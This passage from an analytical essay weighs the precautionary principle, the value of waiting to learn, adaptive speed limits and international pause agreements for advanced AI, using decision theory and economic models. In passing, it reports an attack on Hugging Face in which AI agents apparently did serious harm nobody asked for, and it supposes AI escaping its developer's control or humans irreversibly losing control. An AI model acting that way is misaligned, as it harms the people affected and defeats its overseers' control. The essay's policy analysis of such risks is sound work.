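These questions also reveal little about how much risk people would accept. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's proposal that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would tolerate from continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since 35 releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not. He also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for a 1,000-year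 life, but he has no survey to support this.

Polls about the danger itself are hard to interpret. A survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Either many people feel they can do nothing about the danger, or they answered the extinction question without much thought.

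Public preferences should therefore carry more weight on how much risk to accept for a longer life than on how large the risk is or how much a pause would reduce it. Voters are entitled to decide the first question because it depends on what they value, but they are poorly placed to estimate the other two. Consent matters for pausing AI as well as for developing it, because a patient who dies during a pause didn't agree to it either. American polls also leave out children, who have the most years to lose, and everyone outside the US, who make up about 96% of the world's population.

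## Applying precaution when the benefits are large

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. The 5% and 10% in the survey that Jones cites are only medians of experts' guesses. Precautionary principles are rules for when to act against a serious threat without waiting for a reliable estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor think uncertainty about AI's dangers counts against restricting it. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they wrote that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He is right that uncertainty does not justify ignoring a danger, and the same applies to the benefits, which are just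 as uncertain.

### Three rules under one name

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to the mildest version of the precautionary principle, which is only that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions like this a truism, though useful against companies that demand proof of harm before they are regulated. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a threat could still, in theory, require precautionary regulation. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, however, so anyone who uses it to defend a pause on AI still has to estimate what the pause would cost.

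A stronger version of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof. Environmentalists, scientists and lawyers who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the good reason that a company that must show its product is safe has an incentive to test it, while one that is free to sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to investigate. This applies well to AI because developers have the models, the engineers and the records of what went wrong.

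How much of AI's benefits this version of precaution would give up depends on what developers have to prove. If they have to pass a fixed set of tests, the requirement amounts to a condition on release. If they have to show with near-certainty that a superintelligence is safe, it amounts to a ban for now, since nobody knows what evidence would be enough.

The strongest version of precaution is a duty to avoid the worst outcome. A European conference on protecting the seas declared in the 1990s that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. This wording leaves out the activity's benefits.

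Some rules fall between these versions. Sunstein describes one that requires a margin of safety, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The treaty by Scher and colleagues resembles this rule because it limits training to less computation than was already used to train some models that anyone can download. People arguing about AI often switch between versions. A campaigner may defend precaution with the modest wording from Rio and then demand a ban that only the strongest version could support.

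### When both choices are dangerous

Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all". In the cases people argue about, acting and not acting both create risks, so the principle forbids both.

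This objection applies well to AI. The rule forbids releasing a new model because it might help somebody make a pathogen, and forbids withholding it because that might delay a cancer treatment. It also forbids waiting six months, which carries some of each risk. In the middle case for cancer, delaying AI's benefits by a year means 375,000 more deaths, and anyone who takes precautions based on speculative evidence can't reject that figure for being speculative.

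Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than gains they never received, so a cure that comes late troubles them less than a drug that does harm. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the side effects of solving a problem, as when Germany closed nuclear plants and burned more coal. With AI, people can overlook the risks of the technology as well as the risks of restricting it. Somebody who has lost a parent to cancer may vividly picture AI helping to cure the disease and hardly think about someone using it to make a pathogen.

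The best reply to Sunstein is to apply the duty of precaution only to catastrophes. A risk of human extinction would then trigger the rule but a delayed cancer drug would not, so the rule would no longer forbid everything. But this solves the problem by giving those 375,000 deaths no weight. A defensible principle needs a reason to let the worst case override them.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered such a reason in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, with option A you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B.

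As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and limited the rule to cases in which

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
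- the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they could not accept;
- the threats are realistic.

Hopster finds that all scholars of the subject seem to agree that a threat must be realistic, not a far-fetched fantasy, to justify precaution. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but not that they could kill everyone. Still, many of the people who build these systems take extinction seriously and can describe how it might happen, which is probably enough to meet a condition meant to exclude fantasies.

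*Unreliable probabilities.* AI mostly meets this condition too. Sunstein later asked in *‘We simply do not know’* whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubted that anyone has a basis for answering. Tokson thinks experts can use precedents, such as extinctions caused by invasive species, to estimate the chances that people build extremely capable AI, that it pursues the wrong goals and that it then wipes people out. They could then multiply the three together. But if each chance could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also argues that the uncertainty justifies maximin, but that argument becomes weaker if his estimates are reliable.

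People may know enough to avoid maximin without knowing the exact risk. Suppose everyone agrees that a launch carries a risk of extinction between 6% and 25%, but nobody can narrow that range. In Jones's model with γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for an AI that only raises growth to 10%, and 29% for one that also halves the death rate. The whole range is therefore too high for the first AI and acceptable for the second. *‘We simply do not know’* recommends this kind of break-even test whenever the uncertainty has limits, and adds that unlimited uncertainty is rare.

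Extinction is obviously an unacceptable outcome. The cautious option must also be acceptable, which is harder to establish because it depends on who is choosing.

### Who cares little about the gains?

The size of AI's benefits matters because one condition for precaution is that people care little about what they could gain. A ban on stronger AI would leave people with existing models, ordinary medical progress and ordinary economic growth. A healthy person with a good income may not want much more than that, particularly if extra money loses its value as quickly as it does in Jones's model with bounded utility. For that person, the condition holds fairly well if AI would mainly make people richer.

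Precaution is easier to justify when people would still have an acceptable minimum without AI's benefits. That is not true of a woman with a slow but fatal disease that AI could make curable in time to save her. A ban guarantees her only the years of illness she already expects. If she has 10 years left without a cure and would have 30 with one, launching the AI raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below two-thirds. She may still oppose the launch for her children's sake, but the cure is not an unimportant extra for her. If AI could slow ageing, nearly everyone would be in a milder version of her position.

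Defenders of the condition can read it differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Aldred's proposal that "caring little" means that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The sick woman could then value the cure enormously and still have to accept that it doesn't justify risking everyone's life. This is a reasonable moral view, but it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. People also accept small risks to life every day for convenience, which fits badly with this view.

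Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions for precaution because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. *‘We simply do not know’* objects that the principle is trivial if precaution costs little, and that his conditions aren't met if it costs a lot. It adds that removing AI's worst cases would also remove "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

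Another problem with maximin, especially for judging pauses, is that it compares only the worst possible outcomes, however unlikely they are. If people pause for a year and then launch superintelligence at a risk of 8% instead of 10%, the worst case is still extinction, so maximin counts the pause as no improvement. Tokson overlooks this when he uses maximin to defend rules that would merely reduce the risk, such as the basic safety requirements in a Californian bill of 2024. Only a ban that prevents superintelligence removes that worst case. Such a ban also gives up the most benefits, so maximin supports restriction most clearly where Gardiner's condition about gains is hardest to meet.

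A related rule, minimax regret, gives the benefits some weight without using probabilities. For each option, people find the largest amount by which it could leave them worse off than the best option would have, and they choose the option for which that amount is smallest. Bostrom's figures for remaining life give the following comparison.

| | If AI would go well | If AI would kill everyone | Worst case | Largest regret |
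|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
| Ban | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Maximin favours the ban, while minimax regret favours the launch. If success raised remaining life only to 48 years, the ban's largest regret would be eight years and both rules would favour it. Minimax regret switches to the launch when success would raise remaining life above 80 years, the same point at which expected value would switch if the risk were 50%. With two possible futures, minimax regret therefore amounts to treating them as equally likely, and it favours launching at risks most people would find appalling.

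Sunstein ends up more sympathetic to precaution than his early attack suggests. When people face a real catastrophe of unknown probability and can't safely wait to learn more, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and if they turn out to be excessive, "well, so be it". That dismisses the harm of excessive precaution too quickly in the case of AI, where it could lead to many deaths. His better suggestion is a rough comparison that doesn't require probabilities, in which people ask how much worse one worst case is than the other and how much they would lose by avoiding the worse one.

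### Steel's test of consistency

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep the principle strong without letting it forbid everything. In his account, a usable version specifies how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take when both conditions are met. These parts must satisfy a requirement of proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

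Suppose a version of the precautionary principle applies to anything that could cause a million early deaths, given a plausible scientific account of how, and the proposed precaution is a ten-year pause on AI. AI might kill far more than a million people, so the principle recommends the pause. But if AI would save 375,000 cancer patients a year, the pause would mean 3.75 million extra deaths, so the principle also recommends against it. A one-year pause would mean 375,000 extra deaths, which is below the threshold, so the principle can recommend it without contradiction. If AI would instead prevent all deaths, even a one-year pause would mean about 62 million extra deaths, and the principle would recommend against that too. The larger the plausible benefits of AI, the fewer restrictions the principle can consistently recommend.

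For efficiency, the government should then choose the least burdensome of the restrictions that pass. For example, if outside tests before release would protect people as well as a one-year pause, it should require the tests.

An advocate can get almost any answer out of Steel's test by choosing how severe a harm must be to count. If only extinction counts, the ten-year pause passes unless there is also a plausible way for the pause to lead to extinction. There may be one, since a pause could push the work into secret military projects that take less care. The advocate could then require evidence stronger than plausibility, but the case for AI causing extinction might not meet that standard either. Steel's test doesn't determine which harms matter most, but it does require people to state their threshold and apply it to their own proposal, which most public arguments fail to do.

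Stewart (2025) raises a further, formal difficulty in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, which builds on work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One rule he examines rejects whichever option is more likely to be catastrophic. If two options are equally likely to be catastrophic, it allows both. So if two AI policies carry the same risk of extinction but one is more likely to produce cures, common sense favors that one, while the rule allows either. Stewart proves that such a rule conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, we should make a better outcome more likely.

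Defenders can handle this case by letting benefits break ties, as Stewart acknowledges. But benefits would then matter only between policies with the same risk of extinction, so a policy that cut that risk by one in a trillion would still beat one that cured cancer.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would accept that consequence. They reserve the principle for ruin, by which they mean global harm that nobody can reverse. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back, because he can't place another bet. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

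1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of being ruined at least once reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99.3% after 50,000. A risk that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time, and people who keep accepting it will eventually be ruined. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. On that view, even a tiny chance of ruin has an infinite expected harm, which outweighs any finite gain.

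They wrote about genetically modified crops, not AI, and wanted severe limits on them. They were more lenient about nuclear power because they thought its harm was limited and better understood. *‘We simply do not know’* remarks that genetically modified crops now look like a badly dated example, which is a warning about identifying ruin from theory alone. Even so, a superintelligence beyond human control would fit their description much better than a crop does.

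Their point about repetition is correct, and it supports Häggström's warning against judging each new model separately. If a country accepted a total risk of 5% over 20 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.26%.

Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin makes ruin certain only if the risk per exposure stays high enough. If the first release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total risk never reaches 2%. We don't know whether risks from AI will shrink like that, and more capable models could make them grow.

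Refusing to build AI would still leave humanity exposed to other extinction risks. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together carry a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the chance over 1,000 years is about 63%. Taleb and colleagues treat ordinary natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for billions of years, but we have no such record for modern weapons. If a safe superintelligence would end these dangers, the argument for avoiding ruin can support building it.

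Infinite values cause the most trouble. If extinction is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, then an improvement that lasts forever is infinitely good too. And if launching AI and banning it both carry some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, even if one chance is 20% and the other is one in a billion. People need finite values to say that the smaller chance is better, and with finite values, a large enough gain can justify some risk.

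### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Large finite values cause much of the same problem as infinite ones. By Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster, the next billion years could hold 10³⁰ lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would then save 10¹⁵ lives on average, over 100,000 times the number of people alive today. This arithmetic would justify almost any restriction, almost regardless of how many people died because of the delay.

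Enthusiasts can also base an argument on a tiny chance of a huge outcome. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI would let people live for a trillion years, that adds a million years to everyone's expected life, and waiting seems intolerable. But nobody can tell whether a given law raises or lowers the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion, so nobody knows whether the huge result of such a calculation should be positive or negative.

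One remedy is to cap the value of any outcome. Suppose the whole future counts for at most 1,000 times as much as the lives of everyone alive now. Reducing the risk by one in a quadrillion is then worth less than a hundredth of a life. To be justified, a ten-year pause that caused 3.75 million deaths would have to reduce the risk by about one in 2.2 million, which is still a very small reduction. On the benefit side, if a single life can be worth at most 10,000 years, the one-in-a-million chance of near-immortality adds less than four days.

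The limits reduce the value given to the largest potential benefits while still counting the loss of 8.2 billion existing lives in full, so on balance they favour caution about risks of a few per cent. Oddly, though, they imply that someone whose life had already reached the limit would see no value in doubling it. The choice of limit is also a moral judgement that largely determines how much weight the future gets.

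Another remedy is to ignore any probability at or below some threshold, say one in a million. This excludes the trillion-year lives, the one-in-a-quadrillion reductions, and Bostrom's claim that a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in 100 million. It doesn't affect a 5% risk of extinction or a 5% chance that AI prevents most cancer deaths, so it doesn't resolve the main dispute about AI.

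A threshold is easy to abuse, because people can divide a risk until each piece is small enough to ignore. A total risk of one in 100,000, spread evenly over 100 releases, is one in ten million each time. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole series of releases. For the same reason, a company can't dismiss the effect of a six-week delay as negligible if many such delays together would reduce the risk usefully.

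### How to test a precautionary argument

1. Identify the version. If the claim is only that regulators needn't wait for proof, grant it and ask whether the measure is worth its cost. If the claim is that developers must prove safety, ask what would count as proof and whether anyone could supply it. If the claim is that people must avoid the worst outcome at any price, it has to meet Gardiner's conditions.
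2. Test those conditions for the people who would bear the cost, including the sick. Someone who thinks the benefits are small should say what estimate that rests on.
3. Apply the same version to the restriction, with the same threshold for harm and the same standard of evidence. If a plausible story is enough to condemn a model, a plausible story about deaths from delay is enough to condemn a pause.
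4. If the version forbids both, try a milder or shorter restriction. If every option still fails, drop that version and compare the options using ranges of probabilities.

The permanent ban on superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, because no developer could ever lift the ban by proving a system safe. Maximin applies when the probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable and the gains given up are small. The first two conditions hold for extinction from AI. The third holds for a voter who expects only faster growth from AI, but not for one who expects it to slow ageing. The ban's own worst outcome would also be extinction if it drove the work to a country with weaker safeguards, so maximin would support it only if other countries joined and enforcement were close to perfect.

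The bill's pause on advanced development, which lasts until a new agency has written its rules, is closer to moving the burden of proof. The decision to adopt it should depend on whether a careful developer could meet those rules and how many patients would miss out on treatment during the pause.

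## Setting rules while the risks are still uncertain

Regulators who don't know how dangerous AI is may be able to find out by waiting. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody makes AI safer in the meantime, because people can cancel a launch that turns out to be too dangerous. How much this strengthens the case for a pause depends on what they would learn and what they would lose by waiting.

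### What waiting to learn is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the logic in 1974 for choices such as whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore. An example with invented numbers shows how it applies to AI.

A new system would bring 10 units of benefit this year. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case it brings another 100 units in later years. There is a 20% chance that it does 200 units of harm later, which nobody can prevent once the system has launched. Launching now is worth

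10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 50.

People who wait a year and find out whether the system is safe will launch it only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. They lose this year's 10 units but avoid an expected loss of 40.

Waiting is better here only because the launch is irreversible and people learn more during the year. If they could withdraw a harmful system after its first year, launching now would be worth 10 + 80 = 90. If they learned nothing during the year, they would face the same gamble at the end of it, but it would be worth only 40, so launching at once would have been better. The difference between 80 and 40 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. If the chance of learning the answer during the year is ℓ, waiting is worth 40 + 40ℓ, which beats launching only if ℓ is above 25%. Anyone who wants a pause "to learn more"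 should say what people would learn and how likely they are to learn it.

Deaths during the wait are irreversible too. Suppose 2 of this year's 10 units come from keeping alive patients who would otherwise die this year, and that they would live for another 30 years if the system is safe. Waiting then loses a further 0.8 × 2 × 30 = 48 units, on top of the original 10. The total of 58 is more than the 40 that waiting saves, so launching now is better. If the possible harm were extinction, it would be far greater than 200 units, and waiting could again be the better choice. Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether to launch or wait, because both can do permanent harm.

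### Why a better technology may deserve slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors that switched can't go back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

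Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come. In one example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then add the others, slowly at first and then faster.

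Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. A new technology that improves by 2.6% a year should take about 40 years to reach every sector, while one that improves by 3.8% should take almost 60.

This happens partly because the damage grows along with the technology. A permanent harm that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so losing a few early years of use matters less.

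The $500 is so large because 3.8% is almost equal to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5% instead, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula still supports gradual adoption, but the paradox disappears because the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. They also show that faster growth favours faster adoption in sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces. Faster growth could therefore be a reason to adopt a tool that drafts letters sooner but an agent that runs a power grid later.

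The model supports limiting the use of AI better than it supports pausing its development. It assumes that the technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it, so delaying adoption loses only the output the technology would have produced in the meantime. Pausing development would also delay the improvement. The model also assumes that a technology does no harm until a sector adopts it, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased AI model.

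Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the expected harm to everyone else. With the example's starting figures and 2.6% growth, the tax would be about 36% of a sector's output if a disaster would harm outsiders by as much as the sector produces. Regulators may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector, and a single tax can't change which sectors adopt first, even when that order is badly wrong. For example, a social media company might profit from spreading disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-damage sectors use the technology freely while forbidding it in the most dangerous ones until a set date.

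### Harms that people discover only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that people discover by using the technology. If use is the only way to discover a harm, slowing adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify the delay.

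This is the assumption that divides them, and it can reverse the verdict in the two-period example. If people learn nothing without using the system, waiting is worth 40 and launching is worth 50. But they could also start with a trial. Suppose 5% of users get the system for the first year, that this is enough to reveal whether it is safe, and that any harm is 5% as large. The trial is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 = 78.5,

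far more than either alternative. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest that early adoption in a few sectors could be a useful experiment if it helps people learn.

A trial is much less useful if even a small one can cause the whole disaster. An agent that escapes its developer's control could do this, unlike a chatbot that makes pupils lazy. If a harmful system does 200 units of damage even when only 5% of users have it, the trial is worth just 40.5 units.

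Neither assumption fits every harm from AI. Schools may have to use chatbots to learn whether they weaken pupils' skills, but a laboratory can test whether a model helps people make pathogens before anyone outside has access. People learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack, but they discovered the danger because a developer ran a strong model, not because the public used it or time passed. Researchers could learn about such dangers during a pause only if they were allowed to keep testing the strongest models, preferably with better containment than OpenAI had.

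### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't later scale it down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about the harms than society does or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

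The rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology at each date if she controlled it and had only public information. She makes that level the cap and raises it faster or slower as new information arrives. The firm can do what it likes below the cap.

If the firm has no private information, it does no worse for society than the regulator would have done by steering the technology directly. If it privately discovers a danger, it may stop short of the cap. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any danger that makes it hold back would also make society want to hold back. Stopping early can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

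Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the regulator would at some point see an improvement on any other rule with this guarantee and want to switch. A firm that expected this might change its behaviour to influence her. Their result extends their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which the cap also changed with the regulator's beliefs but people learned only by developing the technology.

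The guarantee is only that the result will be at least as good as the regulator could get from public information, which might be very poor. Giving outside evaluators access to AI models, as Amodei proposed, would therefore make the limit more useful. The theoretical model also includes only one firm, and a company racing against rivals might find a danger and keep going anyway.

For a slowdown, the result favours limits that respond to evidence over a pause of fixed length. Amodei's extendable waiting period is a rough version of such a limit. In Bostrom's testing model, letting test results set the date also did better than fixing it in advance, though only modestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where today's limit should be. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because later models had not done significant harm and scaling them up taught people a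 lot. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after they published the current version of their paper in June 2026, weakens the first reason.

### Risk per month and risk per advance

How a slowdown affects risk depends on where the risk comes from. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with each advance. A model already in use may cause a catastrophe in any month, so the risk from it adds up over time. Training a stronger model adds a separate risk, because nobody yet knows how that model will behave.

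A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to reach some higher level, running the models along the way adds a hazard of 0.005 a month, and the advances add 0.27 in total.

| | Hazard from time | Hazard from advances | Probability of catastrophe |
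|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.09 | 0.27 | 30% |
| Half speed, 36 months | 0.18 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Half speed, if slower advances are half as dangerous | 0.18 | 0.135 | 27% |

In the second row, the slowdown makes people less safe because they make the same advances but spend twice as long exposed to the models in between. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, or if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as in the third row. A complete stop avoids the danger from new advances but leaves the danger from existing models.

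Gan finds the same effect in a more detailed model. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting the share of computing power spent on research into stronger AI models would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring developers to use 21-month-old AI models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay from this rule comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

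An early 12-month pause would lower the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research were useless, because developers would keep adding chips during the pause and then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause while models are still weak is therefore safer than one that leaves people living alongside a very dangerous model. The early pause's benefit disappears, though, if rushing through those stages is itself dangerous enough.

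### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments that slow AI down may want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that the delay won't be long enough to lose the lead to a rival. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. That depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

His scenario follows the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The cap on the combined monthly hazard from the three leading companies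 is 0.0492, or about 1.6% per company.

Without any safety research, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard just by running. Research would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. The whole period can last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company would need more than 30 months, so no rule could satisfy both promises.

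Under Gan's solution, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research and stops making its models more capable. It then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have taken 50% of the company's computing power takes 12.5%, and the other 87.5% can go to more safety research. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

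At that 69% level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The table compares this policy with versions that reduce that loss by leaving customers more computing power. "Assumed" means the productivity in the main scenario.

| | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
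|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the cap | 75% | none | none |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of assumed | 8% (2% at assumed productivity) | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for a year, then return to the usual share for safety | 108% of assumed | 9% at assumed productivity | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then use the cheapest mix that meets the cap | 100% of assumed | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

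The loss would feel larger than 13% suggests, because customers would get no services for 30 months. The five-year figure is low because services would be much more valuable towards the end, when models are stronger and chips more plentiful. The loss equals nearly 1.8 times everything customers would have received in the first two years at full speed. Unlike most proposed pauses, this policy also cuts off existing models. A hospital that relied on AI would have to do without it, and Gan's measure of services doesn't count any resulting deaths.

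If better evidence let regulators rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed, the loss from the promises would fall from 13% to 4.1% of five-year services. That is a strong reason to fund measurements now of how much safety research reduces danger, and to finish them before setting the cap. Regulators would also have to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since a company could label one as the other.

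The monthly cap alone doesn't keep the total risk low. A company that ran at the limit for all 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe. The chance is only 8% under Gan's policy because the hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A government that cares about the total risk should therefore limit it as well as the monthly rate.

The two limits also have different effects if safety research is less productive than assumed. If it were half as productive, a developer that slowed down just enough to meet the cap would fall 25 months behind. If it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months. Under rules that fix how companies divide their computing power, the dates would stay the same and the risk would rise instead. A government will prefer those rules if it fears a rival more than losing control of AI, and the cap if it fears losing control more.

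Pausing immediately to learn isn't always best. In a version where research productivity triples as models improve, but half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months in. That leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, pausing immediately is best and leaves a 15% risk. This partly supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause, though waiting too long may let the danger pass the cap before the pause begins.

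All these numbers rest on forecasters' judgments and Gan's own choices, not on measurements. The 75% is far above the survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites. If all the hazards shrank in proportion, someone who put the full-speed risk at 5% would expect the strictest policy to cut it to about 0.3%. Customers would still lose 13% of services, but the risk would fall by less than five percentage points instead of 67.

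### How long two countries can pause

The 12-month limit applies when the rival doesn't pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause by both a leading country and a follower six months behind, such as the United States and China. The countries face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as AI companies, because each would gain most by secretly advancing while the other waits. Monitoring has to detect cheating early enough for the other country to restart before it loses its position.

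At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, falling to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The gap between the countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating.

The agreement can last until that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 units if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If m is the rate at which inspectors would catch a cheat per month, and w is the number of months available to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

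m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] = 0.383.

Each country gives up 27m units to monitoring. Neither will give up more than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The response time must therefore be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months.

| | Last month in which both countries would keep pausing |
|---|---|
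| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never starts |

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. In the main example, a pause carries a 10% risk and a race carries a 40% risk. With the much higher risks from his scenario, the countries would keep pausing only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat of a restart wouldn't deter the follower. Even when the condition holds, it ensures only that cheating brings no gain on average. At the minimum level of monitoring,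 a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

How much a mutual pause reduces the danger depends on what happens after it ends. If the first country to finish development then ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI for defence, a 24-month pause cuts the combined risk from 80% to 7%. If the other country continues until it finishes too, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%. An agreement to pause therefore also needs terms for restarting development.

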